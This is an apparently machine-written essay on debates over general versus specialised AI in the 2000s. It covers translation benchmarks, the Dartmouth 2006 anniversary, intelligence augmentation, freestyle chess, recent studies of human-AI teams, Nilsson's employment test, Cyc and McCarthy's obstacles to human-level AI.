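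Suppose the only human translation of a sentence is "the minister met the delegation in Cairo on Sunday". The translation "the minister met the delegation on Sunday in Cairo" is also correct. It matches all 9 words, 6 of 8 two-word sequences, 3 of 7 three-word sequences and 2 of 6 four-word sequences, which gives a score of 0.57. The translation "the minister met the delegation in Cairo on Monday" scores higher, at 0.86, although it has the wrong day.

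Such accidents matter less over 100 articles, and the four human versions gave systems credit for more of the possible wordings. NIST reported that BLEU generally ranked systems in the same order as human assessors did, though it could not pick up subtle differences between good translations. These are the scores of the eight sites that entered both languages under the same limits on training data:

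| Site | Arabic to English | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 0.5131 | 0.3531 |
| University of Southern California (ISI) | 0.4657 | 0.3073 |
| IBM | 0.4646 | 0.2571 |
| University of Maryland | 0.4497 | 0.3000 |
| Johns Hopkins and Cambridge | 0.4348 | 0.2827 |
| University of Edinburgh | 0.3970 | 0.2513 |
| SYSTRAN | 0.1079 | 0.1471 |
| MITRE | 0.0772 | 0.0542 |

Google won both contests with a statistical system. SYSTRAN, a company with decades of experience in rule-based translation, scored far lower. The gap in scores probably exaggerates the difference in quality, because a statistical system builds its output from sequences of words that human translators have used, and BLEU counts such sequences.

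Scores like these let researchers measure small improvements. One team ran its 2004 and 2005 systems on the same Arabic articles from the 2005 test, and the newer system scored 40.5 out of 100, up from 35.6. On the 2004 articles the gain was only 0.2, which shows the risk of relying on a single test. Researchers into general intelligence could not compare their systems this way. Outsiders also noticed the method's results. The blog post *can be aptly compared with challenges* (2008) called statistical translation arguably the area of language processing with the most remarkable progress.

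The rules that made the contest fair also favoured specialised systems. A program that could translate an article, answer questions about it and then learn to play chess would have received credit only for the translation. Its designers would have needed to divide their time among all three abilities, while their competitors worked only on translation. The designers could expect to lose each year until general understanding began to improve the program's translations, and they might have run out of money first.

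In its 2005 entry, the British company Linear B let people who knew no Arabic choose among English phrases that its system suggested and look up the spelling of names with a search engine. NIST listed the result separately, partly because these people knew about events after the cut-off date. The entry's BLEU score of 0.4300 would have put it sixth, but human judges ranked it first among the several Arabic entries they rated. The organisers were right to keep it out of the ranking, since they wanted to compare algorithms. But a contest that excludes people's knowledge of the world gives researchers no reason to build machines with that knowledge.

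A translation system could also score well on the story about the kite without working out that Jane has no money. Success at the shared task therefore did little to remove McDermott's obstacle. NIST warned that its scores did not show how well the systems would perform in applications. For the 2006 round, NIST (2006) also used three other automatic measures and human assessment, but its public results included only BLEU scores.

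The contests did encourage generality in one way. Google's statistical method came first in two unrelated languages, and a team using such a method could move to a third by collecting more translated text, whereas a team of grammarians had to start over. McCarthy thought researchers should choose problems for what they reveal about the underlying mechanism, as geneticists chose the fruit fly. On that view, shared tasks are a good idea if their designers choose them for that reason rather than for immediate practical benefit.

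### The dispute over method at Dartmouth

Senior researchers who returned to Dartmouth in July 2006 for the fiftieth anniversary disagreed about whether AI should imitate people at all. Pat Langley, then at Stanford, argued that the field had to return to its roots in psychology to achieve human-level AI. In *Cognitive Architectures and General Intelligent Systems*, he complained, much as the AGI community did, that the field had largely abandoned its original aim of general intelligence.

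Langley proposed working instead on cognitive architectures, such as Soar and ACT-R. An architecture specifies the parts of a mind that stay the same across tasks, such as its memory systems, the form in which it stores knowledge and the way it learns. People are the only example of general intelligence that anyone can study, and Langley saw psychological findings as useful hints for searching the enormous number of possible designs. He did not insist on copying people in every detail.

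Charniak, who had once analysed the story of Jane and the kite, argued the other side. He told the meeting that "Statistics has taken over natural language processing because it works." He had already observed in *The Statistical Natural Language Processing Revolution* (2000) that statistical methods increasingly dominated the field. Norvig added that searching the web's vast data showed promise for some of AI's traditional problems, though not in a way that resembled human thought. He gave the example of translation between Arabic and English, which had become reasonably accurate even though nobody on the research staff spoke Arabic.

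The NIST scores support Charniak and Norvig on translation. They don't refute Langley, who was talking about what human-level AI would require. He objected partly to the choice of task, and a method's success at a task doesn't show that the task was the right one to study. But his own side's method had achieved little. In 2006 no cognitive model could fully understand language or solve problems that a young child finds simple.

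The two sides may also have been closer than they sounded. If people are statistical learners themselves, studying human learning and engineering software could lead to similar methods. In 1967 E. Mark Gold proved that a learner who hears only correct sentences cannot always identify the grammar behind them, even for some simple formal languages. If the learner guesses a grammar that allows too much, no correct sentence will contradict it. Many linguists took this as evidence that children are born with much of their grammar. But in 1969 James Horning showed that learning is possible if the grammar gives each rule a probability. If the learner expects to hear a sentence often but never does, that is evidence against the guessed grammar. Norvig later used this result to argue that human language learning probably involves something like statistical inference, though he admitted that nobody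 knew yet.

Nilsson told the Dartmouth meeting that there are many routes to the summit. This was sensible advice for a field that couldn't tell which route was best, but on shared tasks, approaches that produced immediate results got most of the credit.

### Space exploration and the division of labour

Norvig's parallel with "Artificial General Space Exploration", which *Google and Continuous Improvement* reports, also suggests why general intelligence might be the wrong research target. Engineers design engines, heat shields and radio links, each with its own tests, rather than working on space exploration in general, and the ability to explore space grows out of their work. By analogy, AI researchers should work on vision, translation and planning, and general intelligence would grow out of that work.

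The analogy with space exploration proves less than that, because somebody has to make the specialised parts work together. The Apollo programme had thousands of specialists, but it also had people responsible for integrating their work and a goal everybody understood, which was to land a man on the Moon and bring him home before 1970. A heavier heat shield meant less fuel or fewer instruments, and somebody had to decide between them. AI in 2007 had plenty of specialists but very few people working on the whole. The analogy therefore supports specialised research but gives little reason to do nothing else. It also supports McDermott's argument, since Apollo had the kind of clear goal he wanted.

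Nick Szabo, a computer scientist who had designed a forerunner of Bitcoin, went further in a 2011 blog post. He argued that general intelligence contradicts the extreme specialisation of a modern economy. Machines had taken over human thinking gradually, starting with arithmetic and moving on to logic, accounting and typesetting. Each of these abilities had its own period of rapid growth, while intelligence in general had none. He doubted that general intelligence exists, even in people, and thought that if it did, specialised machines would beat it soundly in the marketplace.

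Szabo also had a technical reason to expect machine learning to advance quickly in a few areas and slowly elsewhere. He had worked with evolutionary algorithms, programs that try out many designs, keep the best and vary them. To find the best, the program needs an accurate simulation of whatever the design is for. Electronic circuits are easy to simulate, and most of the useful inventions that the computer scientist John Koza had produced with such methods over about twenty years involved circuits. Most of the world is much harder to simulate. This is a good argument about learning from simulations, but it is weaker against systems that learn from records of what people have done, as Google's translation system did.

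Companies had their own reasons to specialise. According to Corwin's report on the 2007 Summit, the AI entrepreneur Barney Pell observed that AGI is hard and that firms have many incentives to prefer incremental research. They have to watch their profits, and an ambitious project with an uncertain result is difficult to justify. Szabo made the stronger claim that customers would not want a general machine even if somebody built one.

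The division of labour among people is a weak basis for that claim. A surgeon and a tax accountant do different work, but they started with the same kind of brain, and either could probably have learned the other's job. An economy can be extremely specialised partly because its workers are general learners who can train for new jobs as they are needed. By that comparison, a machine that could learn any trade would fit well into a modern economy. One of Szabo's readers replied that the market already rewarded breadth, since Google wanted to answer any question a user might ask.

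General machines have also beaten specialised ones before. In 1969 a Japanese calculator company asked Intel for a set of custom chips. Intel instead proposed a small general-purpose processor that could be programmed to do the same work, and from 1971 it also sold the chip to other customers. A custom circuit is usually faster at its one job, but designing it costs money.

The same calculation would apply to AI. Suppose a specialised program costs $1 million to develop and does each job for $1 less than a general machine would. It pays for itself only if customers need that job done more than a million times. Szabo's specialised programs would win the large markets, such as translation and web search, leaving the general machine with jobs that come up a few hundred times or only once.

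## The case that specialised systems working with people would be enough

People can do the jobs that come up only once, so those jobs don't require a general machine. A person can usually make some progress on an unfamiliar problem, and can use specialised programs for the parts those programs do well. Norvig made this case in *Creating Tools of Narrow Superintelligence*, an interview about the Singularity that a blog reposted on 4 August 2008.

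He probably gave the interview at the Singularity Summit in September 2007. He told the interviewer that he had come partly because "a bunch of my friends are here", and he borrowed a test for advanced AI that Pell used in his talk at the meeting. The Singularity Institute also interviewed other people around that time. Its team recorded the futurist Jamais Cascio the night before the Summit, according to IEET's *Jamais Argues for an Open Source Singularity* (2007). *SIAI Interview with Steve Omohundro* (Omohundro, 2009) dates that interview, on self-improving AI, to October 2007.

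### Superhuman in some directions

When the interviewer asked whether people could build greater-than-human intelligence, Norvig answered that they already had. His desktop calculator worked out square roots much faster than he could. Google's search engine covered more pages than any person could and found them faster, although it didn't understand them as a person would. Such programs were superhuman in some ways and subhuman in others. A more general superhuman intelligence might come someday, he said, but "until that day" the interesting work was using these narrow tools to connect people and improve those connections. He had told Goertzel something similar about building useful tools.

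Norvig's argument requires only that people and programs are good at different things and can divide a job without losing too much time passing results back and forth. It does not depend on calling a calculator intelligent, which is a stretch.

Norvig's example was someone who searches for a medical problem without knowing the medical terms. She types in everyday words and gets a document that is roughly on the subject. She reads it, picks up the proper terms and searches again. The search engine scans billions of pages, far more than she ever could, but she has to recognise which term fits her case because the search engine can't. Norvig wanted to shorten the step in which she learns the terms, so that she would get the right page even if she began with the wrong words, but he did not want Google to work out what she needed and drive to the store to buy it for her.

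This division of labour also fits his definition of AI. His textbook avoided the philosophical disputes about thinking and consciousness by defining AI as the search for the best possible program for a given task on a given machine, which means somebody has to supply the task. His own staff normally worked this way in 2007, when about 100 computer scientists worked for him on projects as different as medical records and machine translation, according to MIT Technology Review's *Q&A* (2007).

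### A weak claim and a strong one

The claim that specialised tools and people are enough has a weak and a strong form. The weak form is that building such tools is the best use of effort for now, and someone who believes it can still expect AGI and look forward to it. The strong form is that nobody will ever need general systems, because people with good enough tools can do everything worth doing. Anyone who believes that would see little point in AGI even if it were free.

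Norvig's words support only the weak claim, because "until that day" implies that the arrangement might end. When the interviewer asked about life after the Singularity, he also described what people would gain from general AI. He expected a computer that passed Pell's test, by being able to get most of the jobs that a high-school graduate gets, to make the world much richer. He thought it would free people from a great deal of labour, as servants had once freed middle-class women to campaign for the vote, but that the gap between rich and poor would grow. Specialised tools can't free people from work in this way if a person has to operate them.

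The strong claim, that specialised systems would be enough, is harder to find. Corwin (2007) reports Pell's point in *More on the Singularity Summit 2007* that specialised systems often perform outstandingly, and adds that since most companies focus on a particular product, narrow AI "might be all they ever need". But that remark is about individual companies, and Pell went on to argue that general intelligence might become essential to some products. One of his examples was military robots. The rules of combat keep changing, and a robot that could recognise and adapt to each change would not need people to reprogram it.

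Szabo came closer to the strong claim in 2011, when he predicted that specialised machines would beat general ones in the marketplace. But his argument had little to do with how well people and machines work together.

A sceptic could accept all of Norvig's points about tools and still object to the weak claim as advice for a whole field, because if every researcher worked on tools until general intelligence arrived, nobody would be working on general intelligence. Norvig expected general intelligence to grow out of continuous innovation in specialised subjects, which would answer this objection. Without that expectation, the weak claim is advice for most researchers, and leaves open whether a few should work on general intelligence directly.

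### Licklider, Engelbart and Frederick Brooks

Norvig's proposal belongs to a tradition almost as old as AI, called intelligence augmentation. Its aim is to use computers to extend what people can do, instead of building machines that replace their judgment. One of its founding texts is *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960) by J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist who soon afterwards took charge of the US military's funding for computer research. Licklider proposed a close partnership in which people would set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results, while computers did the routine work in between.

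J. C. R. Licklider had a little evidence that most intellectual work was routine. In the spring and summer of 1957 he recorded how he spent his working hours. About 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on preparing to think, by finding information, calculating and plotting graphs. He once wanted to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech through noise. No two experimenters had measured the noise in the same way, so he spent several hours converting their figures, and then saw the answer in a few seconds. He admitted that a sample of one was inadequate.

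Licklider thought the partnership between people and computers was "probably not the ultimate paradigm" and conceded that machines alone might dominate thinking in the distant future. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking by themselves until 1980. Licklider reckoned that this left five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, but said the fifteen "may be 10 or 500". The case for building tools for people for now depends heavily on that number. If machines were 500 years from doing such thinking by themselves, almost everyone should build tools for people, but if they were ten years away, a tool that took five years to develop would be useful for only five.

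Douglas Engelbart was an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute who later invented the computer mouse. In his 1962 report *Augmenting Human Intellect*, he treated a trained person together with her tools, language and methods as a single system for researchers to improve. In *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect* (1963), he defined augmentation as increasing a person's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it and find solutions.

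Engelbart illustrated the idea with an imaginary writing machine. A writer would pass a stylus over a printed line, and the machine would type out a copy. This would save a little typing, but he thought the larger benefit would come from how it changed the writer's work. Someone who can rearrange old drafts quickly can write down her thoughts in any order and sort them out later, which lets her handle more complicated arguments.

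Frederick Brooks, a computer scientist at the University of North Carolina (not the roboticist Rodney Brooks), made the boldest version of this argument. In 1996 he argued that, at any given level of technology, a person and a machine together can beat a machine that imitates a mind and works alone. He summed this up as "IA > AI", where IA stands for intelligence amplification.

A simple argument supports him. A person working with a machine can always accept its answer, so the team never has to do worse than the machine alone, and it does better whenever she spots a mistake. This would hold however good the machine became. But the argument assumes that she can tell a mistake from a correct answer she doesn't understand, and that the time she spends doesn't matter.

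Even if Brooks was right, the strong claim would not follow. By the same reasoning, a person working with an AGI would beat an AGI working alone. His thesis implies that the team should always include people, but not that the machine should be specialised.

### How much faster tools can make a person

Suppose a job consists of ten tasks that each take a person one hour. Specialised tools can do nine of them ten times faster, and only a person can do the tenth. The nine tasks take 0.9 hours and the tenth still takes one, so the whole job takes 1.9 hours instead of 10. The job is done about 5.3 times faster without any machine having general intelligence.

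Better tools add less than one might expect:

| Speed of the tools | Time for the whole job | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times a person's | 1.9 hours | 5.3 times |
| 100 times | 1.09 hours | 9.2 times |
| 1,000 times | 1.009 hours | 9.9 times |
| Instant | 1 hour | 10 times |

In general, if tools speed up a fraction *p* of the work by a factor *s*, the overall gain is

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*),

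which never exceeds 1/(1 − *p*), however large *s* becomes. The formula is known as Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who made the corresponding point about machines with many processors in 1967. For Licklider's working day, *p* is 0.85. Tools that did his routine work ten times faster would have made him about 4.3 times as productive, and perfect tools about 6.7 times.

These large gains support the weak claim, but the strong claim becomes less plausible as tools improve. With no other tools, a machine that did only the tenth task, at 100 times a person's speed, would shorten the job from 10 hours to 9.01, making it 11 per cent faster. If tools already did the other nine tasks at that speed, the same machine would shorten the job from 1.09 hours to 0.1, making it nearly eleven times as fast. So every improvement in the specialised tools makes it more valuable to automate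 whatever people still do.

Engelbart's writing machine suggests a reply, because the limit of ten applies only if the job stays the same. A researcher with good tools may spend her ten hours differently. If she spends one hour on the task only she can do and nine running the tools at ten times her old speed, she can do routine work that once took 90 hours. She might try many more designs before choosing one. Whether this is worth much depends on the work, since a chemist could find a thousand extra drug candidates very useful, but nobody needs a hundred extra drafts of a letter.

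Another reply is that people may want to keep the last task, choosing the goals, for themselves. In *Peter Norvig*, a later Stanford HAI interview, Norvig argues that now that good algorithms exist, the more pressing questions are what to optimise and whose interests to serve. People could hand those choices to a machine only by giving up their say in the result. This is a good reason for people to stay in charge, but it doesn't show that specialised systems would be enough, since someone can choose a goal and then leave all the work to a general system. Licklider expected people to set the goals "at least in the early years".

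The example also leaves out the time needed to check a tool's work. If the person spends fifteen minutes checking each of the nine results, the job takes 4.15 hours, and the gain falls from 5.3 times to 2.4. How well people with tools do in practice therefore depends a great deal on how easily they can check the output.

### Freestyle chess

Chess provided the best-known evidence that a person with a computer could beat either one alone. In 1998, the year after he lost to Deep Blue, Kasparov played a match in Spain against Veselin Topalov in which both men could consult a computer. The match ended 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier. Kasparov thought the machines had cancelled out his advantage in calculation.

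In 2005 the website Playchess held a freestyle tournament, in which entrants could use any combination of people and programs. Several grandmasters took part with computers. The winners were two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, whose ratings were 1685 and 1398. Under the usual formula, a player whose rating is *d* points below her opponent's can expect to score

1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400))

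points a game. Grandmasters are normally rated at least 2500, so Cramton playing alone could have expected about one point in 110 games against one of them.

The amateurs ran several programs on three computers and were skilled at directing them. They could make the machines search more deeply when the programs disagreed or a position looked important. Kasparov concluded in 2010 that weak players with machines and a better process had beaten both strong computers playing alone and strong players with machines and a worse process.

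For the technology of 2005, the tournament supports both the weak claim and Frederick Brooks's thesis. But it was a single event, and luck could have influenced the short matches in its final rounds. Chess also suits this kind of teamwork unusually well, because the rules are fixed, the programs give numerical evaluations, and the players can test a doubtful move by letting a machine play on from it.

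Later developments were less encouraging for human partners. A player improves on her program only if, when they disagree, she is right more often than it is or can tell when she is right. Suppose they disagree about ten moves in a game, and one of them is right each time. If she is right about six, the team gains by following her. After the program has improved for some years, she may be right about only one, and unless she knows which one, she should stop overriding it.

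Chess engines did improve that much, and by the 2020s the best were far stronger than any human player. The closest thing to freestyle chess at the highest level is correspondence chess, whose international federation lets players use engines and gives them days to think about a move. Almost every game in its recent world championship finals has been a draw. Part of the reason may be that chess is a draw when both sides play well, which would leave players no room to improve on the engine's result. Either way, a skilled person can no longer expect her judgment to win many games that the engine alone would have drawn.

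### Experiments with people and AI

Chess is only one task, and people may stay useful for longer in others. In October 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published the broadest test of this, an analysis of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. Most of the systems were specialised, so the analysis tests the 2007 argument more closely than later studies of chatbots do.

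The three researchers expressed each difference as an effect size,

*g* = (average score of the team − average score of the comparison group) / *s*,

where *s* is the typical spread of scores within a group. Compared with people alone, the teams did better, with an average *g* of 0.64. If scores follow a bell curve, that puts the average team ahead of about 74 per cent of unaided people. Compared with whichever partner was better alone, the teams did worse, with an average *g* of −0.23. Adding the weaker partner usually did some harm.

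Two of the experiments show that people working with a program can do either worse or better than the program alone. In one, people and a program tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The program was right 73 per cent of the time, people 55 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. A person would get the same 69 per cent by using her own judgment on two reviews in nine, chosen at random, and following the program on the rest. In the other experiment, which involved identifying birds in photographs, people scored 81 per cent, the program 73 per cent and the team 90 per cent. People who knew birds well could apparently tell when to trust the program.

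The same pattern held across the whole collection. The team tended to beat both the people and the AI system when the people were better than the system (average *g* of 0.46), but tended to do worse than the system alone when the system was better (average *g* of −0.54). This counts against Frederick Brooks's thesis, because as machines improve, more of the tasks where teams now do best will become tasks where the system does better alone.

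The results are somewhat more favourable to Norvig's proposal. In most of the experiments, the person and the program worked on the same question and the person made the final decision. Very few experiments gave each partner the part of the job it did best, as the search for a medical term does. Teams also did relatively better at creating things, such as text or images, than at making decisions, but only about a tenth of the results concerned creative tasks.

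Studies published since then have mostly paired people with language models, which are much broader tools than the ones Norvig had in mind. In 2025 Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond reported on more than 5,000 customer-support workers whose company gave them an assistant that suggested replies. With the assistant, workers resolved 15 per cent more problems an hour on average. The least experienced gained most, while the most experienced gained a little speed and lost a little quality. The study compared assisted workers with unassisted ones, so it did not test whether the assistant could have served customers without the workers.

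A randomised experiment by Andrew Bean and colleagues, which *Nature Medicine* published in 2026, compared language models working alone with people using them. It gave 1,298 members of the British public descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. The models alone named a relevant condition in about 95 per cent of cases. People who consulted the same models did so in less than 35 per cent, no better than a control group that used search engines or any other method they chose. Some participants left out important symptoms, and some didn't act on good suggestions. Norvig had been right that the connection between the person and the tool needed work, but in this experiment the models were far better at naming conditions on their own.

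People can also be mistaken about whether a tool is helping them. In 2025 METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, asked 16 experienced programmers to complete 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and decided at random which tasks they could use AI for. The programmers expected AI to reduce their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards believed it had reduced it by 20 per cent, but they took 19 per cent longer with AI. They accepted less than half of the code it produced, so they spent part of their time reading, correcting and discarding its work. The simple example with ten tasks doesn't include that time.

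The result did not last. In February 2026 METR reported that programmers from the first study now took an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI, and newly recruited ones 4 per cent less. Both estimates were uncertain enough to be consistent with no gain. They probably understate the benefit, because 30 to 50 per cent of the programmers said they had left out some tasks they did not want to do without AI. This selection effect removed tasks on which AI was likely to help most.

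There is less evidence on how often AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps by themselves, need help with research. Agent Laboratory, a 2025 system that runs experiments and writes up the results, produced better work when people gave it feedback at each stage, according to its developers. In August 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers. They reported using Claude in about 60 per cent of their work, but more than half said they could fully delegate no more than 20 per cent of their work.

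Anthropic's records also showed that people stepped in an average of 6.2 times per coding session in February 2025 and 4.1 times in August, although the tasks became somewhat harder. This suggests that the system needed less help, but the figures come from a company describing its own product, and people may interrupt an agent less because they have come to trust it, whether or not it deserves that trust. In a later interview, Digital Disruption's *AGI Is Here*, Norvig dated the change from specific to general programs to around 2022. He still thought AGI was an unhelpful focus and preferred to make existing systems more reliable and safer. He therefore still held the weak claim, although the systems he wanted to improve were now general.

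## Leading researchers who kept human-level AI as the goal

Norvig's co-author, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, spoke to the fellows of AAAI in 2006 on whether anyone could design an architecture for human-level intelligence, according to the notes by Chao and Aggarwal. Other leading researchers, including John McCarthy, who had given AI its name, and Nils Nilsson, a former president of AAAI, had also kept the field's original goal of human-level AI. They agreed with most of their colleagues that nobody was close to achieving it, but they didn't accept this as a reason to work on something else.

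### Nilsson's employment test

Nilsson argued in *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!*, which AAAI's *AI Magazine* published in 2005, that machines with human-level intelligence would be able to do most of the tasks that people do for pay. His employment test therefore measures the share of ordinary jobs that machines can do acceptably.

The test covers much more than conversation or chess, so a machine that passed the Turing test might still fail it. In the slides of a Stanford lecture, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science* (2008), he gave 22 examples from a list of more than 1,500 jobs, including paralegal, computer programmer, roofer's helper, geographer, dishwasher and marriage counsellor.

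Nilsson argued against trying to pass the employment test by writing 1,500 separate programs. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) quotes his alternative, a general-purpose system that people could teach to do any of the thousands of human jobs. The system would start with built-in abilities that he described as "minimal, although extensive", including the ability to learn.

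The case for building a general system and teaching it each job depends on how many jobs it must cover. Suppose a special-purpose program for one job takes 20 years of an engineer's work, while a general system takes 15,000 years of work to build and another half a year to teach each job. For ten jobs, the special programs take 200 years of work and the general system takes 15,005. For all 1,500 jobs, the special programs take 30,000 years and the general system takes 15,750. So a company that wanted only a translation program was right to build one, and Nilsson could still be right about a field that wanted to cover all 1,500 jobs. The 15,000-year figure is the weak point, since nobody in 2005 knew how to build the general system.

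Nilsson thought AGI was far off but worth working on now. In the abstract of another talk, *Routes to the Summit*, he compared human-level AI to an unclimbed mountain. The climbers had developed such useful equipment that many left for the "green valleys" of biology, business and defence. Most of those who remained agreed that reaching the summit might take another fifty years or longer.

Nilsson wanted more of his colleagues to return to working toward human-level AI. In his 2008 lecture, he listed some two dozen techniques that researchers were applying to genomics, medicine and other fields, and observed that little work was going toward human-level AI. He ended with a graph credited to Peter Hart, who had worked with him on an early robot. The graph showed AI gaining the skills of progressively younger people. AI had the skills of a 40-year-old diagnostician around 1970 and of a 20-year-old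 hot-rod driver in 2005, but had yet to reach those of a ten-year-old child.

### Scoring the test

Nilsson's measure is a fraction, so a scorer has to decide what to count. In general the score is

*E* = Σᵢ *wᵢ* *aᵢ* / Σᵢ *wᵢ*,

where *aᵢ* is 1 if a machine can do job *i* acceptably and 0 if it can't, and *wᵢ* is the weight of that job. Imagine a town with 400 shop assistants, 100 receptionists, 50 dishwashers and one geographer, and machines that can do every job except the shop assistants'. If all jobs have equal weight, the machines score 75 per cent. If each job counts according to the number of people who do it, they score 27 per cent.

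The score also depends on whether the scorer counts tasks or jobs. Nilsson's claim about human-level AI was about tasks, but his test was about jobs. If every job has twenty tasks and machines can do nineteen of them, the score is 95 per cent when counting tasks and zero when counting jobs.

"Acceptably" is also open to argument. In *MIT created duplicate AI workers to tackle thousands of different tasks*, Bove (2026) reports that researchers tested AI on thousands of workplace tasks and found its work mostly "minimally sufficient". Whether that is acceptable might depend on whether an employer needs a rough draft or has to sign the result.

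Jobs also change once machines can do part of them. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, has pointed out that new technology often transforms a whole process instead of doing what people did before. The Argument's *AI can do work. Can it do a job?* gives the example of cash machines, which made branches cheaper to run. So banks opened more of them and employed more tellers, who spent less time counting notes.

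A fair test would have to use a fixed list of jobs, even though some of them would eventually become obsolete. Suppose there are 100 jobs in 2005, machines take over 60 of them completely, and 50 new jobs appear that only people can do. The machines would score 60 per cent on the 2005 list, but 0 out of 90 on a list of the jobs people currently hold, because that list would leave out the 60 jobs the machines had taken over.

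Even a perfect score wouldn't prove that a machine had human-level intelligence, so the test is better at showing that human-level AI has not arrived than at showing that it has. Nilsson claimed that human-level AI implies machines able to do most jobs, but machines able to do most jobs don't imply human-level AI, since 1,500 narrow programs could get the same score as one general learner. An examiner could tell them apart by inventing a new job and measuring how much teaching the system needed.

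It also offers few intermediate steps. Paul Cohen addressed that problem in the same issue of *AI Magazine*, in *If Not Turing's Test, Then What?* (2005). He wanted challenges that would help researchers make progress, and he favoured ones that push a single system to develop a widening range of abilities. A later proposal, the "Woz test", requires a robot to enter a stranger's house and make a cup of coffee. Foresight Institute's *AI* describes it as easier than Nilsson's test and expresses doubt that any robot of the time could have come close to passing it.

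### What a teachable system needs at the start

Nilsson described the built-in abilities as minimal but extensive, which left open how much a system must know before anyone can teach it. His 2008 lecture named two projects then under way that took the educational route, by Nicholas Cassimatis and Doug Lenat, who answered that question very differently.

Cassimatis, a cognitive scientist at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, edited an issue of *AI Magazine* on human-level intelligence in the summer of 2006 with Erik Mueller and Patrick Winston. Its premise was that researchers would have to combine methods from separate subfields and learn from other sciences that study intelligence. The issue included Langley's call to return to psychology. The editors were asking colleagues to at least partly reverse the field's gradual split into specialised groups.

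Cassimatis argued in his own article that a fairly small set of well-integrated mechanisms, which he called a cognitive substrate, could support the whole range of human thought. One reason to believe in something like it is that people's brains have changed little since everyone lived by hunting and gathering, yet they now handle tax law and organic chemistry. If Cassimatis was right, researchers could concentrate on the substrate and leave the rest to learning.

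He tested the idea with a program that worked out the grammatical structure of sentences using only mechanisms from a model of how infants reason about physical objects. The program could treat words as events, so that word order became order in time and a phrase became a whole with parts. Deciding that "Mary" and "she" refer to the same person was then like deciding that a ball rolling out from behind a screen is the one that rolled in.

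This is a good demonstration that two seemingly unrelated abilities can share machinery, but it is far from showing that all abilities do. Cassimatis claimed only that such work might speed up progress toward human-level intelligence.

Lenat thought a system needed an enormous amount of knowledge before it could learn much. Since 1984 he had led Cyc, a project to write down common sense by hand in a form a computer could reason with. To follow the story of Jane and the kite, for example, a program needs to know that guests bring presents, that presents cost money, that children keep coins in piggy banks and that coins rattle. People rarely write such things down because every reader knows them, so a program can't simply pick them up from books. Lenat planned to enter enough of them that the program could then learn faster by reading and asking questions.

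In *The Voice of the Turtle* (2008), based on a talk he gave at Stanford two years earlier, Lenat listed ten factors that he thought had delayed true AI. He still considered it possible, and he wanted colleagues to help build the knowledge base by hand instead of hoping to avoid that work.

The history of Cyc is some evidence against Lenat's timetable. In 1986 he estimated that the project would need 250,000 rules and 350 person-years of work. By 2017 it had about 24.5 million rules and other statements, and had taken more than 1,000 person-years. The two counts may not cover quite the same things, but Cyc still did not learn mostly by itself. Lenat could always reply that it needed more knowledge, and since nobody knew how much was enough, it was hard to show he was wrong.

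### McCarthy's obstacles

A large store of common sense is useful only if a program can reason from it sensibly, and McCarthy thought getting programs to do this was still an unsolved problem. In *From here to human-level AI* (2007), he was confident that people would achieve human-level AI, but thought it almost certainly required new ideas, so nobody could reliably predict a date. He said it might take five years or five hundred, a range about as wide as Licklider's. He was inclined to bet on the twenty-first century, and at Dartmouth in 2006 he had called it likely but not assured by 2056. The paper grew out of a 1996 talk and appeared in the same issue of *Artificial Intelligence* as Goertzel's defence of the Singularity and McDermott's *Level-headed*.

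McCarthy's paper also contains a reply to the case for tools that work with people. He complained that slow progress and the demand for applications had led many researchers to redefine AI so that people did some of the work a human-level program would have to do. Norvig's search engine is an example, because the user has to decide which results matter. In the abstract of a lecture, *From Where AI Is Now to Human-Level AI*, McCarthy added that taking such redefinitions seriously impeded progress, especially by students. Even if search engines were an excellent investment, he could still be right, because a researcher might improve them for years without trying to automate the user's part.

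McCarthy explained that part in detail in the version of the paper from his talk. In most scientific work, and in nearly all AI programs of the time, a person decides in advance which facts are relevant. McCarthy called this a bounded informatic situation. For example, an astronomer who predicts a comet's path may ignore the gas escaping from it, and if the gas turns out to matter, a person has to write a new theory. In ordinary life, which McCarthy called the common sense informatic situation, nobody has chosen the relevant facts in advance, so a human-level program would have to decide for itself which facts matter.

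His example was a physics exam that asks students to find the height of a building with a barometer. The expected answer is to compare the air pressure at the top and the bottom. A student might instead drop the barometer from the roof and time its fall, compare its shadow with the building's, lower it on a string, or offer it to the janitor in exchange for the answer. A human examiner can judge all of these, but nobody could list in advance everything an examiner needs to know.

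One obstacle was the logic itself. In ordinary logic, if a set of facts *A* proves a conclusion *p*, then *A* together with any further facts *B* still proves *p*. Everyday reasoning is different. A travel agent who sells you a ticket concludes that you will be able to fly, but would withdraw the conclusion if you said you planned to turn up naked. Logicians call reasoning of this kind nonmonotonic. McCarthy's own method used rules such as

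Ticket(*x*) ∧ ¬Abnormal(*x*) → CanFly(*x*),

which means that anyone who has a ticket and is not abnormal in some relevant way can fly. The program assumes that as few things are abnormal as the known facts allow. It therefore doesn't need a list of every possible problem before it reaches a conclusion, and it can change its mind when it learns of one. McCarthy had hoped that a simple theory of this type would cover all the common-sense cases he cared about. He admitted that it hadn't worked when he tried it.

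McCarthy wanted programs to have what he called elaboration tolerance, the ability to take in a new fact about a problem without anyone having to restate the whole problem. In a well-known puzzle, missionaries and cannibals must cross a river in a small boat without the cannibals ever outnumbering the missionaries on either bank. A person who knows the puzzle can easily adjust if told that only one missionary can row. McCarthy had written about 25 such variations to test whether a formal description could accommodate them. His list of obstacles also included reasoning about the effects of actions, about contexts and about the program's own mental states.

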